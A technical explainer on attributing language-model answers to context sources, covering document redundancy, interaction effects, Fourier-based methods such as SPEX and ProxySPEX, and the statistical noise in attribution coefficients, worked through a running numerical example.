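In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 1,900 questions about fictional events, which the models could not answer from memory. They gave the models one to five documents per question, each sufficient on its own for GPT-4o to answer it. The table shows the share of questions Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly.

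| Documents in the context | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One document | 72.6% |
| Five exact copies of it | 72.1% |
| Five paraphrases of it | 71.6% |
| Five documents of different genres | 87.8% |

The genres included news, blogs and encyclopedia articles. Different documents helped all four models, while copies and paraphrases made little difference. One likely reason is that a model can miss a fact in one document and still find it in another. The models gave far more correct answers from encyclopedia articles alone than from social media posts alone, even though both contained enough information to answer. Two documents that state the same fact may therefore be only partly redundant.

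Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, also found that adding an exact copy of a key document did not change accuracy. On 200 HotpotQA questions, Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5% correctly with or without the copy, and 28.5% with the document removed.

They then removed pairs of supporting documents for 51 questions and measured the fall in F1, a score for word overlap with the correct answer. Removing one document lowered F1 by 0.205 on average, removing the other by 0.186, and removing both by 0.493. The average interaction is therefore 0.205 + 0.186 − 0.493 = −0.10, which indicates redundancy. In seven of the 51 questions, removing either document alone did no harm, but removing both made the answer wrong. Jain and Vedam call these documents complementary, but they behave like A and B rather than E and F. The redundancy is surprising because HotpotQA questions are meant to require more than one document.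 The model may have learned some of the facts in training or found them elsewhere in the context.

Repetition has more effect when the evidence is disputed. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), four models answered controversial yes-or-no questions and then received documents that opposed their answers. Paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. However, changing an answer took about 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases on average, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents, when the answer changed at all. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims about fictional people and places. The models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

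The bridge example contains such a conflict, because C disputes the date. Suppose a second copy of "1932" adds 1 to the logit when C is present and nothing otherwise. The interaction of A and B is then −4 without C and −3 with it. Because this interaction depends on C, the three sources have a three-way interaction of −3 − (−4) = 1. A formula with terms only for single sources and pairs cannot represent it exactly.

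### Adding a product to the regression

A regression can include a pair by treating the product AB as one more column, which is 1 only when both sources are present. Since max(A, B) = A + B − AB, least squares on the 16 subsets of the original example now gives

ĝ = −2 + 4A + 4B − 4AB − 1.5C.

This is the true formula, so the errors of ±1 disappear and R² rises from 0.72 to 1. The coefficient of the product equals the interaction, −4. For E and F, the same method gives −2 + 4EF, and the coefficients of E and F themselves are 0.

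Adding the product also changes what the other coefficients mean. A's coefficient is now 4 instead of 2, because it measures A's effect when B is missing. A reader who took only the single-source coefficients from this formula would conclude that A and B together contribute 8, and that E and F contribute nothing. The experimenter can keep the original averages by subtracting one half from each entry before multiplying:

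ĝ = −1 + 2A + 2B − 1.5C − 4(A − ½)(B − ½).

The two formulas make identical predictions. The last term of the second is −1 when A and B are both present or both missing, and +1 when only one is present, which is exactly the correction the linear formula lacked.

### Why listing every combination fails

Four sources form only six pairs, so the experimenter can include a product term for each pair in the regression. A third copy of the date would also require a term for the product of all three copies, and longer contexts have far more combinations.

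| Sources in each group | Groups among 32 sources | Groups among 128 sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 496 | 8,128 |
| 3 | 4,960 | 341,376 |
| 4 | 35,960 | 10,668,000 |
| 5 | 201,376 | 264,566,400 |

If only a few groups matter, the number of runs the LASSO needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of columns, one per group. The difficulty is fitting the regression after the runs. With 10,000 runs, a regression on all groups of up to five among 128 sources would need a table of about 2.8 trillion entries. A practical method therefore has to find the few important groups without listing the rest.

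### The Fourier form

The methods that do this write g with signs instead of products. For each source, let s be −1 when the source is present and +1 when it is missing. The sign of a group is the product of its members' signs, so it is −1 when an odd number of them are present. Any function of the removal vector is a weighted sum of these group signs. This is its Fourier form, and for the bridge example it is

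g = 0.25 − s_A − s_B + 0.75s_C − s_A s_B.

With A, B and C present, all three signs are −1, and the formula gives 0.25 + 1 + 1 − 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, as expected. The weight of a group T is its Fourier coefficient, F(T), which is the average of the product of g and the group's sign over all 2ᵈ removal vectors.

The Banzhaf value of source i is −2F(i), which gives 2 each for A and B, and −1.5 for C. Adding the source changes its sign from +1 to −1, which changes its own term by −2F(i). Its terms with other sources also change, but those changes average to zero when all subsets are weighted equally. The same reasoning gives 4F(T) for the average interaction of a pair T, which is −4 for the pair A and B. Kang and colleagues give the general rule as (−2)ᵏF(T) for a group T of k sources.

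The variance of g is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. Here that is 1 + 1 + 0.5625 + 1 = 3.5625. The pair accounts for 1 of this, or 28%, which is exactly the share that the linear formula failed to explain. The Fourier form therefore shows how much accuracy is lost on random removals when each group is omitted.

If D is a third copy of the date, all seven groups formed from A, B and D have a coefficient of −0.5. Each copy has a Banzhaf value of 1. Each pair has an average interaction of −2, because its interaction is −4 when the remaining copy is missing and 0 when that copy is present.

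The Fourier form also gives a source's Shapley value, which is −2 times the sum of F(T)/k over the groups T of odd size k that contain the source. For each of the three copies, that is −2 × (−0.5 − 0.5/3) = 4/3. Pairs have even size and are not in the sum, so Shapley and Banzhaf values agree when sources interact only in pairs.

### SPEX: structured removals

In February 2025, Kang and colleagues introduced SPEX, which searches for the large Fourier coefficients without listing all the groups of sources. It assumes that few coefficients are large and that each of these involves few sources. SPEX removes sources according to a pattern rather than by independent coin flips.

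A small version with two switches works on the bridge example. A is present when switch 1 is on, B is present when switch 2 is on, and C is present when exactly one switch is on. D isn't connected to either switch, so it is always missing. The two switches have four settings:

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Sources present | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | none | −2 |
| on | off | A, C | 0.5 |
| off | on | B, C | 0.5 |
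| on | on | A, B | 2 |

The program computes four averages from these four runs. The first is the plain mean of g. For the second, it reverses the sign of g in the runs where switch 1 is on before averaging. For the third, it does this where switch 2 is on, and for the fourth, where exactly one switch is on. Four averages can't separate 16 coefficients, so the coefficients collide in groups of four, and each average is the sum of one group.

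| Runs with reversed sign | Groups that collide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | the constant, D, ABC, ABCD | 0.25 |
| switch 1 on | A, AD, BC, BCD | −1 |
| switch 2 on | B, BD, AC, ACD | −1 |
| exactly one switch on | C, CD, AB, ABD | 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 |

Collisions are harmless when only one of the colliding coefficients is large. The result of −1 for switch 1 comes entirely from A, but the program can't yet identify A as the source, because AD, BC or BCD could have produced the same number.

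To find out, it repeats the four runs with A's presence and absence swapped. This changes the sign of every coefficient whose group contains A. The result changes from −1 to +1, so the group must be A or AD. Swapping D instead leaves the result at −1, so the group doesn't contain D and must be A alone.

Reversing one source at a time would require 128 extra sets of runs for 128 sources. SPEX instead reverses many sources at once, following a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code that adds check bits to a message so that the receiver can locate and correct a few wrong bits. SPEX represents a group of sources as a string of bits, one per source, with a 1 for each member of the group. It treats this string as a message that should be all zeros, so each 1 counts as an error. The sign changes serve as the check bits, and a standard decoder uses them to locate the errors, which are the group's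 members.

Noise and small colliding coefficients can make some of the observed signs wrong. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, basic decoding is guaranteed to work if the number of sources in the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. The guarantee therefore allows up to three wrong signs for a pair of sources and none for a group of five. SPEX also uses a more flexible decoder that can correct more errors by trying alternatives for the least certain signs.

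The remaining problem is that two large coefficients can collide, as C and AB do in the last row. Reversing A changes that result from −0.25 to 1.75. A single coefficient would have kept its size even if its sign changed, so at least two must be present. SPEX uses three sets of random connections between switches and sources, so groups that collide in one set will often be separate in another. If the program finds from another set that C's coefficient is 0.75, it subtracts 0.75 from −0.25, which leaves −1 for AB. It repeats this until it finds no more groups.

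For 128 sources, Kang and colleagues used eight switches, which have 256 settings. Each set of connections required 41 versions of those runs, one without reversals and 40 with them. The total is

3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs.

Using four switches reduces this to 1,968 runs, but with only 16 averages per version, more large coefficients collide.

### How much the interactions explain

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with regressions that include every group of sources up to a given size. The table shows R² on random removals for HotpotQA, with sentences as sources and the same small Llama model as in their comparison of Shapley and Banzhaf values. A dash means the regression was too large for them to run.

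| Sentences | Single sources | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to groups of four | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |

Interactions clearly matter in these contexts, especially the short ones. In the middle two rows, listing the groups worked slightly better than searching for them with SPEX, but SPEX still runs when listing is impossible. In the longest contexts, however, it left more than a third of the variance unexplained.

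These predictions needed few groups. SPEX used an average of 73 terms for the longest HotpotQA contexts and 82 for film reviews of more than 1,000 words. On those reviews, its R² was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for single words. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, also found that only a small share of possible interactions in language models were large. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when many interactions are large.

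They also checked whether the groups matched the sentences that people had marked as evidence in HotpotQA. For each method, they took the ten strongest interactions and calculated the share of their sentences that people had marked. SPEX scored higher at every number of runs than two regressions that listed all triples. In one context of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three marked sentences. This agreement suggests that the model combined the facts as the question required, although people's marks don't show what the model used.

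### ProxySPEX: random removals and decision trees

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. In May 2025, Butler and colleagues, a team that included most of SPEX's developers, introduced ProxySPEX, which needs about a tenth as many. It has four steps:

1. Remove random sets of sources and record the model's output, as ContextCite does.
2. Fit gradient-boosted decision trees to the results.
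3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in their tests.
4. Optionally, fit a new regression to the same runs using only the selected groups, if this predicts held-out runs better.

A decision tree predicts the output by testing which sources are present, one at a time. For A and B, a tree can first test for A and predict 2 if it is present. If A is absent, the tree tests for B and predicts 2 if B is present and −2 otherwise. Gradient boosting builds many trees in sequence, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. A second tree could subtract 1.5 when C is present.

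The program computes the Fourier coefficients by working up each tree from the bottom. At each split on a source, it combines the two branches' coefficients for each group of sources. Half their sum becomes the group's new coefficient, and half their difference (missing minus present) becomes the coefficient of the group with that source added.

In the first tree, the question about B has −2 on one branch and 2 on the other, which gives a constant of 0 and a coefficient of −2 for B. The question about A has this result on one branch and the constant 2 on the other, and combining them gives a constant of 1 and coefficients of −1 for A, B and AB. The second tree gives a constant of −0.75 and a coefficient of 0.75 for C. Together, the two trees reproduce the bridge example's Fourier form without a list of possible pairs.

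### The hierarchy assumption

Trees find interactions efficiently if the sources in a large group also matter in smaller groups. A tree can then split on A because A has an effect of its own, and capture the interaction by splitting on B next. Butler and colleagues call such interactions hierarchical. In the bridge example, the coefficients for A, B and AB are all large. The same pattern holds for three copies of a date and for three facts that are all needed.

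To test the assumption, they ran SPEX on examples from two tasks until its R² exceeded 0.9, then listed the groups of sources with the largest coefficients. They removed one source at a time from each group and checked whether the smaller group was also on the list. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups were. A stricter measure, which requires every possible subgroup to be on the list, fell as the list grew longer.

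The two tasks were classifying film reviews with DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and matching captions to images with CLIP, an image-text model. Neither model generates answers from a context, so the results are only indirect evidence about the interactions that matter in context attribution.

A specially constructed context can break the assumption. Suppose two notes each say that the labels "yes" and "no" in a table have been swapped. One note reverses the answer, and both together restore it. If the target answer is probable only when exactly one note is present, each note has an average effect of zero, and the only large coefficient belongs to the pair. Splitting a tree on either note first would not improve its predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by showing that boosted trees poorly predicted an artificial function made of ten groups of five sources, with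 no effects from smaller groups.

### ProxySPEX's results and a later method

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four datasets:

- Film reviews of 256 to 512 words, with DistilBERT.
- HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, with a Llama model.
- DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, also with a Llama model.
- Images with captions from MS-COCO, divided into 60 to 85 image patches and words, with CLIP.

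The main text says the Llama models have 8 billion parameters, but the appendix describes a 3-billion-parameter version, so it is unclear which size the results apply to. The number of runs ranged from 2d log₂ d to 8d log₂ d for d sources, which is 1,792 to 7,168 runs for 128 sources.

ProxySPEX predicted the effects of new removals about 15% to 25% better than the LASSO. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs, while the LASSO's accuracy soon levelled off, as expected when the remaining error comes from interactions. SPEX became competitive with the LASSO only at the larger numbers of runs. On the film reviews and the captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. At that ratio, 128 sources would need roughly 3,000 runs instead of 31,488. ProxySPEX was only about three times as fast on the reviews and five times as fast on the captions, because fitting the trees also takes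 time.

Knowing the interactions also helps in choosing which sources to remove. Suppose another source, H, adds 1.5 to the logit on its own, so that g = −2 + 4EF + 1.5H. The linear coefficients are 2 for E, 2 for F and 1.5 for H. Removing the two sources with the highest coefficients, E and F, lowers the logit by 4. Removing E and H lowers it by 5.5, because F has no effect without E. ProxySPEX searches for the best set of a given size instead of taking the sources with the highest individual scores. Removing the sets it chose changed the models' output over 20% more than removing those the LASSO chose.

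ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the language model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) address this remaining weakness with ProxySHAP, introduced in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. ProxySHAP calculates the trees' interactions with a faster method and can then use the same runs to estimate what the trees missed. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, most of which were not about language.

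The correction can add more noise than it removes when there are too few runs. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 sources. With more sources, the number of runs should be far above dᵏ⁻¹, where d is the number of sources and k is the size of the largest group being estimated. For 128 sources and groups of up to three, that means far more than 16,384 runs.

### When a linear fit is enough

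A linear fit is enough to estimate each source's average effect. Adding interaction terms improves the predictions for particular removals but doesn't change the averages. A linear fit is also a good choice if it already predicts held-out removals accurately, as it does for the question about Antarctica.

If the regression predicts poorly and the context is short, the simplest improvement is to add a term for every pair of sources. Thies and colleagues found that a regression with explicitly listed interactions was often competitive with trees, and sometimes better, as long as the number of terms was manageable. Kang and colleagues also recommend listing the groups when there are few enough, and found that a LASSO on group signs usually predicted better than regressions on products.

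For long contexts, the benefit has to justify the extra runs. In the HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX raised R² from 0.53 to 0.63 using tens of thousands of runs, while ContextCite typically uses 32 to 256. An option that takes fewer runs than SPEX is to fit a linear model first, then add pairs only among the ten sources with the largest coefficients. That adds 45 terms, whereas including every pair among 98 sentences would add 4,753. It would find the pairs A and B, and E and F, but it could miss the two notes that swap the labels, because neither note has an effect on average.

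None of these methods handles a fact with many copies well. If ten sources give the date as 1932, all 1,023 groups formed from them have a Fourier coefficient of about −0.004. SPEX then has no small set of large coefficients to find, and random removals almost never take out all ten copies. If an experimenter suspects many copies, it is better to search the text for them and remove them all at once.

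## Noise and uncertainty in the coefficients

The bridge example has only 16 subsets, and a regression on all of them gives the irrelevant source D a coefficient of exactly 0. A long context has too many subsets to run, so the experimenter fits the regression to a random sample of them. D's coefficient then depends on which subsets are in the sample. Repeating the experiment with a new random sample gives every source a somewhat different coefficient.

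LIME, the word-deletion method that ContextCite extends, has the same problem. According to *Green LIME* (2025), the most frequent criticism of LIME is that its explanations differ from run to run. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) adds that the differences can come from the input, the sampling or the model itself, and that a reader of the explanation can't tell which.

### Four causes of error

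The random choice of subsets is one cause of noise in the coefficients. In a small sample, D may be present mostly in runs with exactly one copy of the date, where the linear formula predicts a logit that is 1 too low. The regression then attributes the difference to D.

A second source of error appears when the language model returns only text. The experimenter then has to estimate the probability of "1932" by counting answers, and the count varies between batches. Even a model that returns probabilities may return slightly different ones for the same input, because computers round their arithmetic and a server may add numbers in a different order between requests.

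Interactions cause errors in the coefficients even when every measurement is exact. In the bridge example, the linear formula has errors of plus or minus 1, which a regression on a small sample can wrongly attribute to D. If the formula were exact, a few suitable runs would give every coefficient without error.

| Cause | Scoring the same removals again | Scoring new removals |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of subsets | no help | error shrinks |
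| Sampled answers | error shrinks | error shrinks |
| Numerical differences | error shrinks | error shrinks |
| Interactions | no help | coefficients settle, but predictions stay wrong |

### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimated coefficient and the value it would have with unlimited runs. For balanced removals, least squares gives wᵢ = Σ zᵢy / Σ zᵢ², where zᵢ is +1/2 when source i is present and −1/2 when it is missing. Let s be the residual spread, meaning the standard deviation of the errors that the linear formula leaves. Each run adds one error, multiplied by +1/2 or −1/2, to the numerator. Over n runs these contributions partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of s√n/2. The denominator is n/4, so

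standard error ≈ (s√n/2) / (n/4) = 2s/√n.

In the bridge example every error is +1 or −1, so s = 1. The last column treats the estimates as normally distributed.

| Runs | Standard error | Chance that D gets 0.5 or more, or −0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.35 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.5% |
| 256 | 0.13 | less than 0.01% |

In about one in six experiments of 32 runs each, a document unrelated to bridges gets a score of at least 0.5 in absolute value, a quarter of A's true coefficient. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

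The formula underestimates the standard error when there are nearly as many sources as runs, because chance overlap between the columns makes their effects harder to separate. A rough correction is to replace n with the number of runs minus the number of coefficients, including the intercept. For 98 sources and 128 runs, n becomes 29 and the standard error doubles to 0.37. If each source is kept with a probability p other than one half, the 2 in the formula becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 3.3 when p is 0.9.

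The experimenter doesn't know s but can estimate it from the prediction errors on held-out removals. Errors on the runs used to fit the regression underestimate s, especially when there are many coefficients.

Large false coefficients also become more likely as the number of irrelevant sources grows. With 94 irrelevant sources, the largest false coefficient is typically about 2.7 standard errors from zero, or 0.67 if the standard error is 0.25.

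### Repeating a removal or trying a new one

Suppose each measured logit also contains a random error with standard deviation σ. Averaging k measurements of the same removal reduces it to σ/√k, but leaves s as it was. The standard error becomes

2√(s² + σ²/k) / √n.

With s and σ both equal to 1, an experimenter who can afford 320 model calls could use them in two ways:

| Different removals | Measurements of each | Standard error |
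|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 320 | 1 | 0.16 |

Running new removals is better than repeating old ones, since each new removal reduces both kinds of error. But if the probability is estimated by counting answers, a single answer gives an estimate of 0 or 1, and the logit is infinite. The experimenter can repeat each removal often enough to estimate a logit, though even 20 answers leave a standard error of about 0.46 in the logit when the true probability is 0.62. Alternatively, the experimenter can fit the regression directly to the zeros and ones, which gives coefficients in units of probability instead of logits.

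A few repeats are still useful for estimating σ. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) ran 150 prompts per task and condition five times each on GPT-5.2, which has no setting to fix its random choices. The answers varied 5 to 18 times as much between cues as between repeats, so chance could not explain the effect of the cues.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves that sampling also breaks the rule that Shapley values sum to the total effect. That sum adds the result for each intermediate subset once and subtracts it once. If the program generates a new answer each time, the two results usually differ and no longer cancel. Averaging several answers reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

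Storing one answer per subset and reusing it restores the exact sum, but Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. The stored answer is still only one sample of the model's output, so anything unusual about it affects the scores.

### When the model itself changes

Numerical differences are usually much smaller than a residual spread of 1, but the logit magnifies them when the answer's probability is close to 1. For example, a drop in probability from 0.99999 to 0.99998 lowers the logit by 0.69. Scores are therefore unreliable for an answer whose probability stays near 1 whichever sources are removed.

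Changes to a commercial service can affect the coefficients more than variation between repeated runs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests whether open models can explain closed ones, measured both. It repeated its attributions five times for each model, on 3,270 prompts divided into 27,516 segments. Gemini returned identical outputs in all five repeats, but these had a correlation of only 0.925 with results collected about two months earlier, because the hosted model had changed. Repeats run close together would not have revealed this uncertainty.

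The same study uses repeated runs to work out how well any explanation could predict the scores. If a measured score is a stable part plus independent noise, the correlation ρ between two runs equals the stable part's share of the variance. Even a perfect, noise-free predictor has a squared correlation of at most ρ with a single run. If two runs correlate at 0.8, for example, an explanation can account for at most 80% of the variance in one run. In this study, however, noise explained almost none of the mismatch between different models' scores.

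Direct tests of repeatability are often small. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) ran an analysis with 64 altered prompts ten times for each of three models. The scores for GPT-3.5 had a standard deviation of 0.0046, while those for Llama 3.1 varied most. The test used a single prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", whose six words have only 64 subsets, so the result is weak evidence of repeatability in long contexts.

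Repeated attributions can also give identical scores because they use the same random removals, as happens with the fixed random seeds that Tang and colleagues used. Fixing the seeds is good practice for checking a program, but measuring the uncertainty requires new seeds.

### What the LASSO does to noise

The LASSO sets small coefficients to zero, but the penalty of 0.01 that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use is too small to help much with sources like D. It removes only coefficients smaller than about 0.04 in magnitude. With 32 runs and a standard error of 0.35, D's coefficient is that small in only about 9% of experiments.

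A larger penalty removes more noise but also shrinks the estimates of the real effects more. Setting D to zero in 95% of experiments would require a shrinkage of about 0.69, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.17. The coefficients of A and B would then average about 1.3 instead of 2, and C's about −0.8 instead of −1.5.

When there are more sources than runs, the LASSO may also select the wrong source. Suppose there are 98 sources and 32 runs, and a coin flip decides whether each source is removed in each run. For any given source, there is on average about one other that is present or missing along with it in at least 23 of the runs. If only the first source matters, the regression can still divide the credit between the two or assign most of it to the wrong one. New coin flips produce a different near-match, so repeating the experiment may select a different source.

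Tang and colleagues used ContextCite with 64 removals for a median of 77 sentences, a setup they describe as underdetermined by construction. They suggest this is why a single pass returned few sources and missed many of the original turns. When the data can't determine the coefficients, the fitted values depend partly on the penalty.

The standard errors that statistical software prints for ordinary regressions are not valid for sources selected by the LASSO, because they are calculated as if the experimenter had chosen the sources before seeing the data. If 94 sources are irrelevant, about five will have ordinary 95% intervals that exclude zero by chance, and the LASSO tends to keep those five.

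### Sources with equal scores

A and B both have a true coefficient of 2, so each has an even chance of ranking higher, whether the experimenter uses 32 runs or 32,000. More runs only shrink the gap between their estimated coefficients. If the experimenter repeats the analysis and reports only the top source each time, it will sometimes be A and sometimes B.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained on correlated features. It compared the order of each pair of features across 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The order was unstable for 23% of the pairs, and the least stable pair swapped places about half the time. In tests on artificial data, averaging the scores from about 25 models made them nearly constant. Averaging can show that two features are equally important, but it can't produce a meaningful order between them.

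Reporting similar sources as a group is more informative than reporting each one alone. The coefficients of A and B sum to 4, with a standard error of 0.5 after 32 runs, which is a relative error of 13%, compared with 18% for either coefficient alone. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports a similarly modest gain for training data. Adding up the scores of training tasks from the same generating process raised agreement between repeated attributions from 0.85 to 0.91 for the most stable method and from 0.70 to 0.72 for the least stable.

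*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) instead measures stability by rewording the prompt and comparing the rankings of its parts before and after. Low agreement between the rankings may reflect a real change in how the model uses the context, rather than noise.

### Data Banzhaf

Some averages withstand noisy measurements better than others. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) studied this for training data, where training on the same examples gives a different model each time because training is random. They define a safety margin as the smallest total disturbance of the measured values that could reverse the order of two examples. The definition covers only pairs in which, for subsets of every size, adding one example is on average better than adding the other by at least a fixed amount.

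They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues, a family of averages that includes leave-one-out scores and Shapley values. The values in the table come from their formulas, with the leave-one-out margin set to 1.

| Number of sources | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |

The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally, so an error in any single measurement has little effect on it. A leave-one-out score is the difference between two measurements, so its error is about 1.4σ. In the bridge example, a Banzhaf value from all 16 subsets has an error of 2σ/√16 = 0.5σ. Using 16 runs for leave-one-out scores, by measuring each of the five inputs about three times, would only reduce their error to about 0.8σ.

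Wang and Jia also valued 20 images, five of them mislabeled, in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

This supports ContextCite's coin-flip removals when the experimenter has to count sampled answers. It matters much less when the model returns probabilities, because σ is then close to zero. The theorem also assumes a value for every subset, so the margins in the table don't include the error from running only a sample of the subsets. The theorem doesn't apply to A and B, which have identical effects.

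### More runs, or more useful ones

Extra runs reduce every error in the table of causes except the linear formula's wrong predictions, but they take a lot of compute. With s = 1, a standard error of 0.05 takes 1,600 runs. Liaw and colleagues prove that, for leave-one-out scores, their method can halve the error with about twice as many model evaluations, instead of four times as many. The method needs access to the model's internals and exact measurements, and it assumes that the output changes smoothly as sources are gradually faded out.

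Reducing s also helps. If the regression for the bridge example includes the product of A and B, no error remains, and a small sample can give D a coefficient of exactly 0. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form partly to avoid amplifying measurement noise.

Pairing each removal with its opposite achieves something similar without identifying the interaction. The opposite of keeping A and D is keeping B and C. The actual logits are 2 and 0.5, and the linear formula is 1 too low for both. These errors cancel when we subtract one logit from the other, so the difference of 1.5 matches the coefficients' prediction (2 − 2 + 1.5 + 0). Errors from any interaction between two sources cancel this way, because reversing both sources leaves the interaction's contribution unchanged, but errors from interactions among three sources don't. Each pair also provides only one equation for the coefficients,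 so 32 runs supply 16 equations, a poor tradeoff when the context has 98 sentences.

### Bootstrap intervals and fresh runs

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty from the runs the experimenter already has. If there are 32 runs, the program draws 32 from them at random, allowing repeats, and fits the regression again. After a thousand fits, the middle 95% of a source's coefficients form an interval. The share of fits in which a source has a non-zero coefficient also shows how much the source's selection depends on a few runs.

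The bootstrap needs no new model calls, but each fit contains only about 20 different runs on average, which makes a shortage of data worse. The LASSO shrinks coefficients toward zero, so the intervals can also be too low for A and B. Since the bootstrap only reuses old measurements, it can't show whether a provider has changed the model since they were taken.

A more reliable method is to select sources with one set of runs and measure them with another. Suppose the LASSO keeps sources A, B and C, and also keeps D by chance, giving it a coefficient of 0.6. The experimenter then does 64 new removal runs and fits an ordinary regression with only these four sources. D's new coefficient will be close to 0, with a standard error of about 0.25, because the new runs played no part in choosing D. Refitting on the old runs would remove the LASSO's shrinkage, but D's coefficient would still reflect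 the noise that led to its selection.

During the new runs, the experimenter should keep randomly removing the unselected sources as well as the selected ones. If the unselected sources all stay in place, the coefficients describe a fuller context and may differ from those of the first stage for that reason alone. The second stage requires extra runs and does not recover sources that the first stage missed.

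### Knockoffs

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, fit a LASSO to the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data, and use fake sources to estimate how many of the sources it selects are false positives. For each real source, they add a knockoff to the regression, which is a column of random entries with the same chance of being 1. The knockoffs don't affect which data is removed, so any coefficient they receive must be noise.

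The method then compares each source with its knockoff:

W = max(source's coefficient, 0) − max(knockoff's coefficient, 0).

For an irrelevant source such as D, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones come from irrelevant sources. If ten sources have a W of at least 0.4 and one has a W of −0.4 or less, about one of the ten is probably irrelevant. The experimenter picks the lowest cut-off that keeps the estimated share of irrelevant sources among those selected below a chosen limit, such as 10%.

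Lin and colleagues tested this method on training sets with 5 to 50 planted poisoned sources. On average, at least 95% of the sources it selected were poisoned. It found between 54% and 100% of the poisoned sources, depending on the dataset. Without knockoffs, the share of correct selections was less consistent.

Knockoffs would suit context attribution because the fake columns take no extra model runs, although they double the number of columns in the regression. The formal guarantee is weak when only a few sources matter, however. For a limit of 10%, it bounds the average of

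false selections / (all selections + 10)

at 0.1. If the method always selected a single source and that source was always irrelevant, the result would be 1/11, or about 0.09, and the guarantee would still hold. For an answer that depends on two or three sentences, fresh runs are the stronger check.

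## Negative coefficients: sources that pushed against the answer

In the bridge example, source C has a coefficient of −1.5. Averaged over the sampled subsets, the logit of "1932" is therefore 1.5 lower with C in the context than without it. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so subtracting 1.5 multiplies the odds by e^−1.5, or about 0.22. With A, B and D in the context, the odds of "1932" are 7.4 to 1. Adding C reduces them to 1.65 to 1, and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.62. "1932" is still the most probable answer, so the model still gives it.

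A source with a negative coefficient can still be important. C changes the logit by almost as much as A does on average, while D has no effect. But a list sorted from highest coefficient to lowest puts C below D, so a reader who looks only at the top will miss the one source that conflicts with the answer.

### How support for "1934" lowers "1932"

C gives the date as 1934 and doesn't mention 1932. It lowers the probability of "1932" by raising the probability of "1934", since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

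A language model first computes a raw score z for every candidate token. It then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all the candidates k. Researchers often call these raw scores logits too, but they differ from log(p/(1 − p)), because one candidate's raw score can stay the same while its probability changes.

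The table treats each answer as a single token and uses invented scores that match the bridge formula. A, B and D are present throughout.

| Answer | exp(z) without C | exp(z) with C | Probability without C | Probability with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 7.39 | 7.39 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 1934 | 0.20 | 3.68 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| all others | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

C raises the score of "1934" and leaves the score of "1932" unchanged. The total for all answers other than "1932" rises from 1 to 4.48, which is e^1.5, so the logit of "1932" falls by 1.5. Answers other than "1934" all lose probability, so C would also have a negative coefficient for "1933" or "1940". Its negative coefficient for "1932" is therefore not evidence that C concerns that year in particular.

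Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, derive an exact formula for a change of this kind:

change in log p(y) = change in z_y − Σ a_k × (change in z_k).

The weights a_k add up to 1 and depend on each candidate's probability before and after the change. In the table, only the score of "1934" changes, rising by 2.91. Its weight is 0.119, so the log-probability of "1932" falls by 0.119 × 2.91 = 0.35.

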